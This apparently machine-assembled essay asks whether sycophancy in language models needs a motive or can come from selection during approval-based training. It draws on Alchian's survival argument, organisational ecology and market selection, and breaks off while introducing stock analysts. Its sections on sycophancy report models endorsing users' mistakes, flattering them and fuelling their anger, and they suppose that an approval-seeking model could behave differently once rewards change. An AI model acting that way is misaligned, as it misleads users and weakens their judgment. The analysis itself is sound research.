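# Selection without intent as an explanation of flattering behaviour

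## Flattery, motive and selection: the question and its terms

Flattery, in everyday speech, is insincere or excessive praise, and people usually explain it by what the flatterer wants. Economists, sociologists, biologists and philosophers have developed another kind of explanation, in which a behaviour becomes common because those who show it persist or multiply while others disappear, without anyone having to intend the result. These theories have a new application in language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train the models partly on human approval, and the models tend to agree with their users, even when the users are wrong.

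Imagine two advisers who tell a ruler that his plan for a campaign is sound. The first wants promotion and expects the ruler to reward agreement. He would call the plan sound whatever he thought of it. The second believes it is sound, and she holds her post because the ruler dismissed the advisers who doubted it. Anyone who heard only the two answers could not tell which adviser was which.

The first adviser has a motive, which is an internal state that leads him to choose actions because he expects them to bring about a certain result, here approval and then promotion. He offers the ruler motivated flattery, which is praise or agreement that a speaker gives in order to win favour, whatever the speaker believes. Even if he happens to think well of the plan, he is still flattering the ruler, because his opinion plays no part in his answer.

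Her belief explains what she says, while the dismissals explain why the ruler hears the same belief from everyone around him. The second is a selection explanation, in which a trait is common because something kept or copied its bearers more often than others. It holds whether or not the ruler wanted agreeable company, since he may have dismissed the doubters only because he thought they were fools.

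Philosophers of biology disagree about how much selection can explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* describes one side as holding that selection explains only facts about populations. The other side holds that it also explains why particular individuals have their traits, because an individual's parentage is part of its identity. The narrower view is clearly right about a single round of dismissals. The dismissals explain why the court is full of believers, but not why the second adviser believes, since she held her belief before anyone lost a post.

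Selection requires that candidates differ (variation), that some kinds last or multiply more than others (differential retention), and that later candidates tend to resemble the ones that lasted (some form of inheritance). The best-known version of this list comes from the biologist Richard Lewontin. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, tested it and its rivals against awkward cases. One of these, which he calls culling, closely matches the example of the court. Suppose that ten of twenty advisers think the plan sound and ten doubt it, and the ruler dismisses eight of the doubters. Ten of the remaining twelve approve, so the share in favour has risen from 50 to 83 per cent without anyone changing their mind.

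Godfrey-Smith concludes that culling alone is only part of evolution by natural selection. Filling the eight empty posts shows what inheritance adds. If the ruler draws replacements from a public that is evenly split, four of the eight will approve and the share in favour will fall back to 70 per cent. If the surviving advisers pick successors who think as they do, the share will stay near 83 per cent, and the next round of dismissals will start from there. Godfrey-Smith requires only that parent and offspring resemble each other more than individuals picked at random from different generations. He also allows for cases in which somebody does the choosing, so his account can cover rulers choosing advisers and human raters choosing answers.

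Real organisations may work in a similar way. Jackson and Chung (2008), in *The People Make the Place Complicated*, summarise a model by the psychologist Ben Schneider in which organisations attract people like their existing members, select similar ones from among them, and lose those who don't fit. These departures are a form of culling, while attraction and recruitment act as inheritance because they make newcomers resemble existing members.

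### Sycophancy and how researchers measure it

Flattering behaviour in language models is usually called sycophancy. Here the term means a model's tendency to endorse or praise a user's view beyond what accuracy or sound judgment supports, whether or not the model has a motive. In ordinary English, the word does imply a motive. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, found that dictionary definitions centre on insincere praise of the powerful out of self-interest, and that early writing on AI safety often kept this sense of strategy. Later research mostly dropped it, and Ye and colleagues do too, arguing that researchers can seldom observe intent directly.

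Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, treat only inappropriate agreement as a fault, meaning agreement where the context called for correction, qualification or resistance. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, propose three conditions for sycophancy: the user gives a cue, the answer shifts towards it, and the shift reduces accuracy, scrutiny or independence. A reader can apply either test to a transcript without judging why the model answered as it did.

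Measurements of sycophancy also record behaviour, and would give the same results whether a motive or a habit produced it. *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) identifies five methods. Experimenters give the model a user with a stated identity, ask "Are you sure?" after a correct answer, plant misleading words in a question, pair an image with a false description, or have another model grade the answers. All five record outputs, as does a classifier that Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, ran on conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. The classifier checked whether Claude pushed back, held its position under challenge, praised in proportion to merit and spoke frankly. According to results quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, 9 per cent of the conversations contained sycophantic behaviour, compared with 38 per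 cent of those about spirituality and 25 per cent of those about relationships.

Better experimental design can rule out some rival explanations. *BASIL* (2025) criticises tests that merely count changed answers, because a change may be a reasonable response to evidence in the user's message. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) analysed only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, so ignorance does not explain cases where the model then repeats a user's mistake.

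That result also distinguishes the model from the second adviser, who would call the plan sound no matter who asked. But it does not show that the model is like the first adviser, who expects a reward. A learned tendency to repeat whatever the user has just asserted would produce the same data without sincere belief or any expectation of reward, so a language model may resemble neither adviser.

### How a model learns from approval

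Developers build a chatbot's model in stages. First they pretrain it on an enormous body of text, adjusting it until it predicts well how a passage will continue. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) notes that this involves modelling the beliefs, intentions and desires of the people in the text, since what people want affects what they write and do next. The developers then teach the model to follow instructions, and then train it on approval. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025) sets out step by step in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Raters compare answers to the same question and mark the one they prefer. A second program, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to score each answer as a stand-in for the raters' preference. The language model then writes many new answers, the reward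 model scores them, and the developers' software adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

RLHF is now one part of a longer process, which also includes training on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Approval signals can also come from users as well as paid raters. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, after training it partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger, and the company withdrew the update within days. OpenAI judged that several changes, including the use of these clicks, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company's written rules for its models already discouraged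 the behaviour. If this explanation is right, the flattery resulted from what the training rewarded, without anyone intending it.

How strongly raters favour agreement is less clear than this episode suggests. Ye and colleagues surveyed 106 experts, and 88.7 per cent agreed that RLHF or similar preference training is the primary cause of sycophancy. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined the preference data and found only a weak preference for agreement. In a well-known set of crowdworkers' judgments from Anthropic, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5 per cent of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9 per cent, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where the public compares models, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries.

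The difference is sharper than the averages show. When the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while the Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Agreement is therefore retained more often than disagreement in some of the data that developers train on, but this depends on whom they ask and about what, rather than reflecting a uniform human taste for flattery.

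Training also differs from the ruler's dismissals in that it changes the system whose answers it scores, while the ruler only chose among people whose minds were already formed. Training might therefore produce only a habit of agreeing, or it might produce something that works like the first adviser's ambition.

### Three senses of equivalence

Are selected agreement and motivated flattery the same thing, for practical or theoretical purposes? The answer depends on what one compares.

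Two systems are equivalent in training if they give the same answers in the situations on which selection acted. The two advisers are equivalent in this sense, because both approved the plan when the ruler asked about it, and both kept their posts. This condition is easy to meet, since any adviser who remained after the dismissals meets it.

Equivalence under change also requires the two to respond alike when the audience, the rewards or the available means change. The advisers would respond differently. If the ruler dies and his heir is known to detest the plan, the careerist immediately starts criticizing it, while the believer goes on defending it. If the old ruler instead offers a prize for well-founded objections, the careerist starts looking for some, while the believer reports that she has none. If a scout's alarming dispatch reaches the advisers before the ruler, the careerist has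 a reason to hide it, whereas the believer has a reason to read it and may come to doubt the plan herself. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on how training shapes what a system seeks, similarly argues that quite different motivations can all earn an AI system the highest reward in training and still lead to different conduct afterwards.

Two systems are equivalent in effect if they do the same thing to the listener's beliefs and choices, whatever produces their answers. The ruler marches whichever adviser he hears, and he learns equally little from either, since he has made sure that any adviser who remains will say yes. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports experiments that measured such effects. People who had talked to sycophantic models became less willing to repair a conflict and more convinced that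 they were in the right. They also rated the sycophantic answers as better and trusted the models more. Establishing these effects did not require knowing whether the models had motives.

The dispute is mostly about whether a habit and a motive would still produce the same behaviour if developers changed the raters, or if the model gained new ways of influencing the person it talks to. Hardly anyone denies that the two can look the same in training, or that both can do a listener the same harm. After such a change, a model with a habit should keep responding to the old cue, while a model with a motive should find new means to the same end, some of which might look nothing like agreement.

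Another difficulty with such tests is that researchers disagree about what it takes to have a goal. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) distinguishes a behavioural approach, which attributes intentions wherever doing so helps to predict what a system does, from a mechanistic approach, which looks for distinct states inside it. The behavioural approach yields an as-if explanation, which predicts a system's behaviour by describing it as though it pursued a goal, without claiming that it has one. The essay on behavioural selection uses "motivation" in this sense, as a label that helps to predict decisions. The first adviser's motive, by contrast, is a state of his that produces the answer. Evidence that a model acts as if it sought approval is therefore weaker than evidence that it has a motive, though it may be enough for someone who only needs to predict the model's behaviour.

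There are four competing views of flattering behaviour in language models. The first is that knowing what the audience rewards is enough to explain a model's agreement, whatever its motive. This view draws on the economist Armen Alchian's argument that success does not depend on motive. The second, from the philosophy of biology, is that agreement can have a purpose without an intention, because a trait's purpose is whatever effect explains why it lasted. The third, which Germani and Spitale (2026) defend in *Complacent, Not Sycophantic*, is that flattery requires a motive, and that a language model can be complacent but never sycophantic. The fourth, for which the essay on behavioural selection is a main source, is that training can itself produce a motive, because a system that seeks approval will tend to behave in the ways that training rewards.

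## Alchian's argument that success does not depend on motive

In the 1940s economists argued over whether employers behave as the textbooks describe. The textbook firm hires workers until hiring another would add more to costs than to revenue. Richard Lester argued that the theory was wrong because employers don't think in such terms, and Fritz Machlup defended it by arguing that they do. Armen Alchian, an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles, thought both positions irrelevant, as Levallois recounts in *One Analogy Can Hide Another* (2008). While also working for the RAND Corporation, a research institute funded by the US Air Force, Alchian found that the usual formulas for predicting the labour cost of building aircraft were wrong by 25 per cent on average, and he came to see uncertainty as a major obstacle to rational choice.

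### Profit as a test after the event

Alchian's *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) begins by arguing that the instruction to maximise profits gives no guidance when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a workshop can make either of two products. The first might bring anything from a loss of 50 to a profit of 150, and the second a profit of anything from 20 to 40. The first does better on average, but it could easily earn less than the second. Alchian, following the economist Gerhard Tintner, calls it nonsensical to ask which choice maximises profit, because each has a spread of possible outcomes and the spreads overlap. The owner may prefer one spread to the other, but her preference depends on how much risk she will accept, which the instruction to maximise profits doesn't settle. A rule of always choosing the higher average ignores that risk.

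Profits are definite once the year is over. Firms that made money can carry on, and firms that keep losing it eventually close. Alchian therefore treats profit as a test of survival rather than an aim. To pass, a firm needs only some profit, not the maximum, and it makes that profit by being better than its actual competitors. He compares this with a race, in which the fastest runner wins even if everyone loafs. It makes no difference whether a firm succeeds by careful reasoning, habit or luck.

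### Survival without foresight

To show how much the test can explain by itself, Alchian first removed all foresight and motive from his model, which he admitted was unrealistic. He notes that plants "grow" towards the sunny side of a building without wanting to, because the leaves that happen to get more light grow faster. Survivors may look as if they changed to suit their environment, which would be adaptation, when the environment has "adopted" them by favouring those who already suited it. A careerist adviser adapts to the ruler, whereas a sincere believer is adopted, because he already suited the ruler and kept his post when others were dismissed.

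In Alchian's next example, thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads they choose at random. Only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which one can predict that all the traffic will soon be there, although he knows nothing about the drivers. People who see only the successful drivers might call them far-sighted. If someone then moves the petrol to another road, some of the drivers stranded on that road can start again, and the pattern of traffic changes although no driver has changed course.

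Even a long run of success can be due to luck. Alchian illustrates this with a thought experiment from the French mathematician Émile Borel. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins against each other, once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when its players are level again. According to Alchian, a hundred or so pairs would still be playing after ten years, and about a dozen after a thousand years if the players left the game to their heirs. The chance that a pair has not drawn level after *N* tosses is roughly √(2/(π*N*)), so making the game a hundred times longer leaves a tenth as many pairs. Assuming play every day of the year, the formula gives about 80 pairs after ten years and 8 after a thousand, slightly fewer than Alchian's figures. A firm that has lasted a century may therefore have been lucky, and nobody can rule this out without knowing how many firms started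 and what risks they took.

Borel's game also shows a limit of the argument. The remaining players are no better at tossing coins than those who left, so their survival doesn't explain why any skill or habit is common. An explanation by selection requires a trait that affected who survived.

Alchian's example about wages bears on the quarrel between Lester and Machlup. Wages rise, and every employer who answers a questionnaire reports that he has not adjusted his workforce. Alchian gives no figures, but a simple calculation shows how the industry's average use of labour per machine can still fall. Suppose one kind of firm spends 60 on wages and 40 on machinery for each unit it makes, and another kind spends 40 on wages and 60 on machinery. A 10 per cent rise in wages takes their costs from 100 each to 106 and 104. If the product sells for 105, the first kind now loses money and the second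 still makes a profit. As firms of the first kind close, the industry comes to use less labour for each machine, even though every employer answered truthfully.

Alchian concludes that individual motivation and foresight, "while sufficient, are not necessary". Employers who foresaw the squeeze and replaced workers with machines would move the average in the same direction. The economist predicts the make-up of the surviving group, and this prediction need not hold for any particular firm. Questionnaires about employers' thinking therefore can't refute it.

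### What Alchian did not claim

Alchian accepted that business owners have purposes, and he puts these back into the model in the second half of his paper. Since owners can't calculate the best course, they copy whatever seems to have worked for others, such as a conventional mark-up on costs or the "proper" amount of advertising. Copying also protects them from blame, because a failed experiment looks less excusable than a failed convention. Because imitation passes successful practices from one firm to another, Alchian treated it as the economic counterpart of heredity. He likewise matched innovation to mutation and positive profit to natural selection. Some owners innovate by accident when they copy a rival badly and the mistake turns out to be profitable.

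Owners also learn by trial and error, but Alchian doubted that this would lead them to the best available course. He gave two conditions for reaching it: owners can tell whether a trial succeeded by comparing its result with those of other possible actions, and the route to the best position rises all the way. A near-sighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks can crawl to the top of one rock, but it might have to go down first to reach the top of the mound. In a changing environment, the first condition fails because the owner can't tell whether the new action or the new circumstances produced the result. An adviser who tries slightly warmer praise each week has the same difficulty if the ruler's temper changes from week to week.

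Selection also works only on what somebody has tried. In Alchian's account, how common a practice becomes depends on how likely firms are to try it and how likely they are to survive if they do. If 10 of 1,000 firms use an excellent practice with a 90 per cent survival rate, and the other 990 use a mediocre one with a 30 per cent survival rate, 9 firms with the excellent practice will survive alongside 297 with the mediocre one. The better practice roughly triples its share but still accounts for only about 3 per cent of the surviving firms. Alchian's colleague Stephen Enke was more optimistic, arguing in 1951 that in the long run intense competition would leave only firms that had come close to the optimum, through luck or skill.

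Some later readers also infer more from survival than Alchian did. Manne and Zywicki (2014), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory*, suggest that apparent defects of profitable firms, such as excessive bureaucracy, may be useful because they restrain people's biases, and treat the persistence of these features as strong evidence of their usefulness. The coin-tossers and the grasshopper are reasons to be careful with that inference, since a feature can last because its owners were lucky or because nobody nearby tried anything better.

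### Friedman's and Becker's versions

Milton Friedman used selection for a different purpose in a 1953 essay on the method of economics. He argued that economists should judge a theory by its predictions, however unrealistic its assumptions. An expert billiard player makes his shots as if he knew the mathematics of angles, and firms likewise behave as if they were maximising their expected returns. Whatever determines a firm's behaviour, the firm will prosper when that behaviour happens to be consistent with maximising returns and lose resources when it isn't. *Special Issue Introduction*, which opens a journal issue on evolutionary theories of organisations, calls Alchian's version much milder, because Alchian expected survivors to be relatively good and Friedman expected them to be optimal.

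Alchian and Friedman also use selection differently. Alchian uses it as the explanation, while Friedman uses it to support an as-if explanation and puts more weight on the theory's record of prediction. An economist could accept that record and still be wrong about why the predictions succeed.

Gary Becker showed in 1962 that demand for a good falls when its price rises even if buyers choose at random, because they have limited money. This result does not require any selection among buyers. Peck (2006) gives a short derivation. A buyer with income *I* who spends a random share α of it on a good with price *p* will buy α*I*/*p* units. Many such buyers will buy ᾱ*I*/*p* units on average, where ᾱ is the average share, so demand falls as *p* rises. If every share from nothing to everything is equally likely, ᾱ is one half, so buyers with 100 to spend will buy 25 units on average at a price of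 2 and 12.5 at a price of 4. A single buyer who maximised a standard utility function would have the same demand curve.

The price in this example changes what people can afford, but nobody goes bankrupt or leaves the market. A court could work the same way. If the ruler's secretary doubles the paperwork for a formal objection, advisers who divide their working hours at random will file fewer objections, even if nobody is dismissed and nobody wants to please the ruler. Becker's treatment of producers is closer to Alchian's argument, because producers can't run losses for ever and a fall in price drives some of them out.

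Becker meant to protect the standard theory from its critics, but his result weakens Friedman's appeal to prediction. *Gary Becker's irrational agents still find an equilibrium* (Murray, 2024) quotes Becker as saying that households behave "as if" they were rational and also "as if" they were irrational, because the main evidence supports both statements equally. *Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)* (2018) adds that it is odd to keep an assumption because it proved superfluous. In *The economic consequences of homo economicus* (2013), Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer accept that random buyers can produce an orderly market, but point out that economists then lose their grounds for calling its results optimal. *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory* surveys six experiments that tested real choices against Becker's random buyers as a rival hypothesis, and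 judges the as-if defence weak.

As Langlois relates in *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction* (2009), the economist Israel Kirzner objected that Becker had not eliminated rationality, because his buyers take prices as given. A full account would have to explain who changes the prices and why. Similarly, at court, the advisers' random behaviour can explain why objections fell, but not why the secretary decided to double the paperwork.

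### Penrose and Winter on what the analogy leaves out

In 1952, Edith Penrose, an economist who studied how firms grow, attacked Alchian's use of biology. Levallois reports in *Why were biological analogies in economics “a bad thing”?* that she distinguished analogies that merely brighten a dull analysis from those meant to explain something. An explanatory analogy works only if the things compared have enough in common, and Penrose thought that firms and organisms do not, because people in firms act on purpose. She held that economists who ignore the search for profit leave out a main cause of what firms do.

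Alchian replied in 1953 that his theory did not depend on the biological analogy, which he had added after readers of an early draft said it would help. This fairly answers the charge about biology, since neither the travellers nor the wage example depends on genes. Levallois argues that the reasoning owes more to statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that derives the steady pressure of a gas from the erratic movements of its molecules. The reply is a weaker answer to Penrose's point about purposes. Alchian could say that he had never denied them, but an argument that works without motives doesn't show how much of an actual change came from motives.

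Penrose also objected that if economists can know which firms will survive, then firms can know how to make a profit (summarised in Gojon, 2023). This is partly answered by the fact that Alchian's economist predicts less than the objection assumes. He can expect a rise in wages to favour firms that use less labour without knowing which product will sell or which machine a given owner should buy. Still, Penrose was right that people can learn what survival requires and begin to aim at it. Once advisers notice whom the ruler dismisses, some of those who doubt the plan will start to praise it. The outside observer's forecast of more agreement is correct whether or not they do this, but if they do, the court will contain careerists as well as believers.

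Penrose also worried that biological language gives the growth of firms an "aura of 'naturalness'" and draws attention away from human decisions and ethics. The worry applies to courts too, because even if no adviser set out to flatter, the ruler still chose to dismiss people. Penrose later softened her view and told the economist Geoffrey Hodgson that she had revised her opinion of evolutionary explanations.

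In *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (1964), Sidney Winter asked when selection would produce the behaviour of profit-maximising firms, and his answer became the starting point for much later work. Both he and Penrose pointed out that Alchian never said clearly what makes a firm's behaviour last. Suppose that firms toss a coin each year to decide whether to charge a high or a low price, and that this year the high price is ruinous. All the survivors will have charged the low price, but about half of them will charge the high one next year. The closures have removed firms without making the successful behaviour more common. Selection can build up over time only if surviving firms tend to repeat the behaviour that helped them survive.

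The imitation Alchian described partly fills this gap by spreading a practice between firms, but the practice must also persist inside each firm long enough for the firm to profit from it. In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*, Winter and Richard Nelson described firms as having capabilities and decision rules at any given time, along with ways of searching for new ones. Decision rules can play the role that genes play in biology, as long as they change slowly compared with the rate at which firms grow and fail.

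### Do markets select accurate agents?

Economists now call the general idea the market selection hypothesis. It holds that the firms that survive competition act as if they maximise profit, and that the investors who survive have correct beliefs. In *Market Competition and Selection*, Blume and Easley (2007) review attempts to prove the hypothesis and find that it holds only under some conditions.

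The case for selection favouring profit maximisers is strongest when prices stay fixed, all firms have access to the same technology, and each firm grows by reinvesting its earnings. Profit maximisers then grow fastest and come to dominate. Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner found a different result when profits are random. In their model, a firm that maximises the expected value of its dividends pays out everything above a certain reserve, and a long enough run of losses will exhaust that reserve. The rule that gives a firm its best chance of surviving therefore differs from the one that makes its owners richest on average. Blume and Easley add, from their own work, that prices change as some firms grow and others shrink, which can alter which firms are profitable. In some cases inefficient firms drive out efficient ones.

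An investor's success depends on how fast her wealth grows over many rounds, and the bet with the highest average return may not make it grow fastest. Suppose a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time and a bet on it pays even money. Someone who stakes everything on heads each time has the highest expected wealth, but only a 0.6 per cent chance of avoiding bankruptcy over ten tosses. Someone who stakes a fifth of her money on heads each time will see it grow by about 2 per cent a toss in the long run. She is following the Kelly rule, which maximises the expected rate of growth. In 1992 Blume and Easley showed that, among traders who save at the same rate, those who follow the corresponding rule in an asset market end up with all the wealth. If nobody follows it, the winners need not be the traders with the most accurate predictions, and a perfectly rational trader can lose out to an irrational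 one.

Sandroni, in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (2000), found conditions under which markets do favour accuracy. If markets are complete, meaning that people can trade claims on every possible event, and if traders are equally patient and some have correct beliefs, then only traders with correct beliefs survive. Their attitude to risk makes no difference. Blume and Easley explain why with an example of two traders who never come to agree about the odds. If one is sure that it rains on half of all days and the other that it rains on a tenth, each thinks the other's long-run forecast is practically impossible and will sell claims that pay out if it comes true. If it does rain on half of all days, the first trader holds the claims that pay out because the second has sold hers.

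This reasoning fails when people can't make all those trades. Optimists may then push the price of an asset so high that a well-informed trader sensibly saves less and spends more now. Her share of wealth shrinks even though she was right. *Special Issue Introduction* also describes a model by Jerker Denrell, Chengwei Liu and Gaël Le Mens, which shows that selection can work against the most skilled firms if luck tends to persist and is occasionally extreme.

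Massari points out in *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* that even when a market successfully selects for accuracy, leaving only the most accurate trader, it loses the benefit of balancing opposite errors. If an enemy has 10,000 men, and one general estimates 8,000 and another 12,000, both are wrong but their average is exactly right. If a ruler keeps only a third general, who estimates 9,000, he has kept the best individual judge but has a worse estimate than the average of the other two.

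### The argument applied to advisers

For advisers, the ruler's approval corresponds to profit, and keeping a post corresponds to staying in business. As with firms, success is relative to the competition. In a court of blunt soldiers, the mildest critic is safe, and no degree of flattery can spread until someone has tried it. The court can select only for traits that last from one audience to the next, such as optimism, a habit of deference or a settled ambition. An adviser who decided by tossing a coin would gain no lasting advantage from having agreed last time, since he would be no more likely to agree the next time.

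Given these conditions, an observer who knows whom the ruler keeps can predict much without knowing anyone's motives. Agreement will become more common while advisers still differ, and it should rise most on subjects where advisers lose their posts for disagreeing. If the ruler stops minding criticism of his taxes but still minds criticism of his wars, frankness should last longer among those who advise on taxes. Asking the advisers whether they are trying to please him would not test these predictions, just as Lester could not test the effect of wages by asking employers.

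The forecast does depend on motive once an heir wants to hear objections, because careerists would change their answers and believers would not. In the Chicago example, traffic could shift to a new road because drivers were already stranded on it. But if the old ruler has dismissed every doubter, a court of sincere believers has no doubters left to promote, and the heir will have to recruit them from outside.

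The argument also does not imply that the advisers who remain will be right about the campaign. Sandroni's mistaken traders lose their wealth because which claims pay out depends on events. But the ruler decides which advisers to keep before his army has met the enemy, and a correct warning helps an adviser's career only if the ruler survives the defeat and remembers who gave it.

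## Organisational ecology: replacing advisers instead of changing them

Alchian allowed for firms that learn as well as firms that fail, but he didn't estimate how much each contributes to change in an industry. In the 1970s most sociologists who studied organisations stressed learning, and assumed that managers reorganise to suit their surroundings. In *The Population Ecology of Organizations* (1977, republished in 2013), Michael Hannan and John Freeman asked why there are so many kinds of organisations. They argued that strong pressures keep most organisations much as they were when they began. If so, the mix of organisations changes mainly because some kinds start up and others fail. This approach became known as organisational ecology. For example, a town's restaurants may turn from table service to fast food because burger bars open and old restaurants close, even if no restaurant changes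 its menu. In Alchian's terms, the environment adopts the organisations that already suit it.

### Why selection might favour inertia

Inertia was a premise of the 1977 article. In 1984 Hannan and Freeman tried to derive it from selection, in an argument that Kelly and Amburgey (1991) set out in *Organizational Inertia and Momentum*. Customers, investors and employees value organisations that deliver the same quality on time and can document how they reached their decisions, perhaps more than they value efficiency. Eastern Airlines, for example, guaranteed every passenger on its shuttle a seat, and in June 1961 it provided an extra aircraft for one person. An organisation can keep such promises only if it works the same way each day, so it formalises its goals and turns its work into routines. Its members then acquire a stake in those routines and defend them. The features that make an organisation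 reliable therefore also make it hard to change, so selection for reliability favours inertia too.

The argument leads to the testable prediction that an organisation runs a higher risk of failure when it changes one of its core features, which are its stated goals, forms of authority, main technology and marketing strategy. It becomes less reliable while it reorganises, so the risk rises even if the new arrangement would have been better. Changes at the periphery, such as a merger with a similar company, should do little harm.

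Hannan, Pòlos and Carroll (2004), in *The evolution of inertia*, later proved in a formal model that selection raises the median level of inertia in a population closed to newcomers. Suppose half of 100 firms are inert and half are flexible, and each year 10 per cent of the inert firms and 30 per cent of the flexible ones fail. After three years, about 36 inert firms and 17 flexible ones remain. The inert share has risen from 50 to 68 per cent, although no firm has become more rigid. The increase comes from culling, as in the ruler's court, and a wave of flexible newcomers could reverse it.

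### Is change dangerous?

Tests of the prediction have given conflicting results. Kelly and Amburgey followed US airlines from 1962 to 1985 and found no link between the number of strategic changes an airline had made and its chance of failing. They also summarise earlier tests. Among voluntary organisations, changes of service area and sponsor were associated with more failures, but changes of goals and structure were not. Among savings and loan associations in California, three kinds of core change raised the risk of failure and five had no effect. The risk may also depend on how recent the change was. Among 1,011 Finnish newspapers over 193 years, a change raised the risk of failure immediately, but the extra risk then declined.

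An average can also hide differences between firms. Dobrev, Kim and Carroll, in *Shifting Gears, Shifting Niches*, collected data on all 2,197 American carmakers they could find between 1885 and 1981. They counted a firm as changing when the midpoint of its range of engine sizes moved. On average, such a move did not significantly change the risk of failure. But when they let the effect vary with firm size, a move raised the risk for firms making between six and roughly a million cars a year. The increase was greatest, at about 70 per cent, for firms making around 2,600. Firms with a wide range of engines were safer, and a range of 67 horsepower was enough to cancel even that increase.

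Cause and effect are hard to separate because firms often change when they are already doing unusually well or badly. *The Causes and Consequences of Organizational Change* (Beck, Brüderl and Woywode, 2002) illustrates this with data on about 1,400 young firms in and around Munich. In a simple comparison, firms that had enlarged their premises grew faster by roughly 10 percentage points a year, but growing firms are the ones that need more space. The advantage vanished when each firm was compared only with itself before and after the change. Replacing the chief executive looked harmless in the simple comparison, but the within-firm comparison showed that it lowered growth by about 10 points.

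Beck and colleagues take this as support for Hannan and Freeman, because they class a new chief executive as a core change. But Singh, House and Tucker classed it as peripheral in their 1986 study of voluntary organisations, and found that it was associated with fewer failures. The prediction is hard to refute while researchers disagree about what belongs to the core. Nearly all the Munich firms also had fewer than ten employees, so replacing the head of one came close to replacing the firm.

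The evidence on age is no clearer. In *Research*, an overview of his own work, Hannan reports that older organisations at first seemed less likely to fail, but that the pattern reversed when he and two colleagues accounted for size. In *Theory and Research in Organizational Ecology*, Singh and Lumsden (1990) found mixed evidence on whether older organisations change less. Older health maintenance organisations, a kind of American health insurer, took longer than younger ones to become profit-making companies, but semiconductor firms moved further from their original strategies as they aged.

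These findings support a weaker claim than the one Hannan and Freeman made in 1984. Some deep changes are dangerous for some organisations, often only for a time. The share of a population's change that comes from replacement therefore has to be measured in each case, because the theory can't predict it.

### Are populations of organisations Darwinian?

The philosophers of science Thomas Reydon and Markus Scholz argued in 2009 that organisational ecology does not describe Darwinian evolution. Dollimore (2013), in *Untangling the Conceptual Issues Raised in Reydon and Scholz's Critique*, explains that their objection concerns how organisational ecologists define a population. These ecologists group organisations by form, such as the daily printed newspaper. If a newspaper gives up print and becomes a website, it leaves the population by definition, so no entirely new form can evolve within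 the group. Biologists instead treat a population as a system of organisms linked by reproduction and other interactions, so its members can come to look quite unlike their ancestors and still belong to it.

Lemos defended the ecologists in the same year. Reydon and Scholz replied in 2010 that a group of organisations that share a form lacks the variation evolution requires. Dollimore accepts their complaint about the definition and agrees that the ecologists have no account of inheritance. But she concludes that the theory is incomplete rather than un-Darwinian. To complete it, she uses the philosopher David Hull's distinction between replicators, which pass on their structure through copying, and interactors, which succeed or fail as wholes. A firm is an interactor, and the knowledge it passes on can serve as a replicator. If a firm discovers a better way of working and others copy it,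 both learning and selection contributed to the result.

This repair works only if the copying can be found. In the adviser case, the objection does not affect culling, because dismissals change who remains whether or not advisers form a lineage. It matters only for explaining why agreement lasts through several generations of staff, which requires inheritance as well as culling.

### Learning to agree, or leaving

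The ecologists' question also applies to the people inside an organisation. Suppose that ten of a ruler's twenty advisers doubt his plan. If four of the doubters change their minds, 14 of the 20, or 70 per cent, will support it. If six doubters leave instead and nobody replaces them, 10 of the remaining 14, or 71 per cent, will support it. The percentages are almost the same, so only a record of what each adviser said and who left can show which happened. Training a language model is closer to the case where advisers change their minds, because it changes a single system.

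Even a complete record would not show why the four advisers came round. They may have found the ruler's arguments convincing, or noticed which opinions were good for a career.

Schneider's 1987 attraction-selection-attrition model describes how organisations attract, select and keep similar people. It gives most weight to joining and leaving, so nobody has to learn to conform. The process starts with the founder, whose goals determine who finds the organisation appealing enough to apply. Schneider thought this could become dangerous, because an organisation full of similar people may fail to notice that the world has changed.

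Susan Jackson and colleagues tested part of the model in *Some Differences Make a Difference* (1991), which followed 93 top management teams in American bank holding companies for four years. Executives who differed more from their teammates in traits such as age, education and career experience were more likely to leave, and more varied teams had higher turnover. Teams that relied on internal recruitment later became more alike. In 1998 Schneider and colleagues reported that among about 13,000 managers from 142 organisations, those in the same organisation tended to have similar personalities. The bank study is better evidence of selection, because similar personalities in a single survey could also result from years of working together. But neither study measured whether the people who left had disagreed with their superiors.

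### Stock analysts who stay silent

Stock analysts make a better test because they put their opinions on record. Brokerage houses employ them to forecast companies' earnings and advise investors whether to buy, hold or sell. On average their forecasts are too high. Critics say that analysts exaggerate their optimism to keep the goodwill of company managers, win investment-banking business and encourage trading. The accounting researchers Maureen McNichols and Patricia O'Brien investigated whether analysts instead mean what they publish but keep quiet about companies they think badly of.

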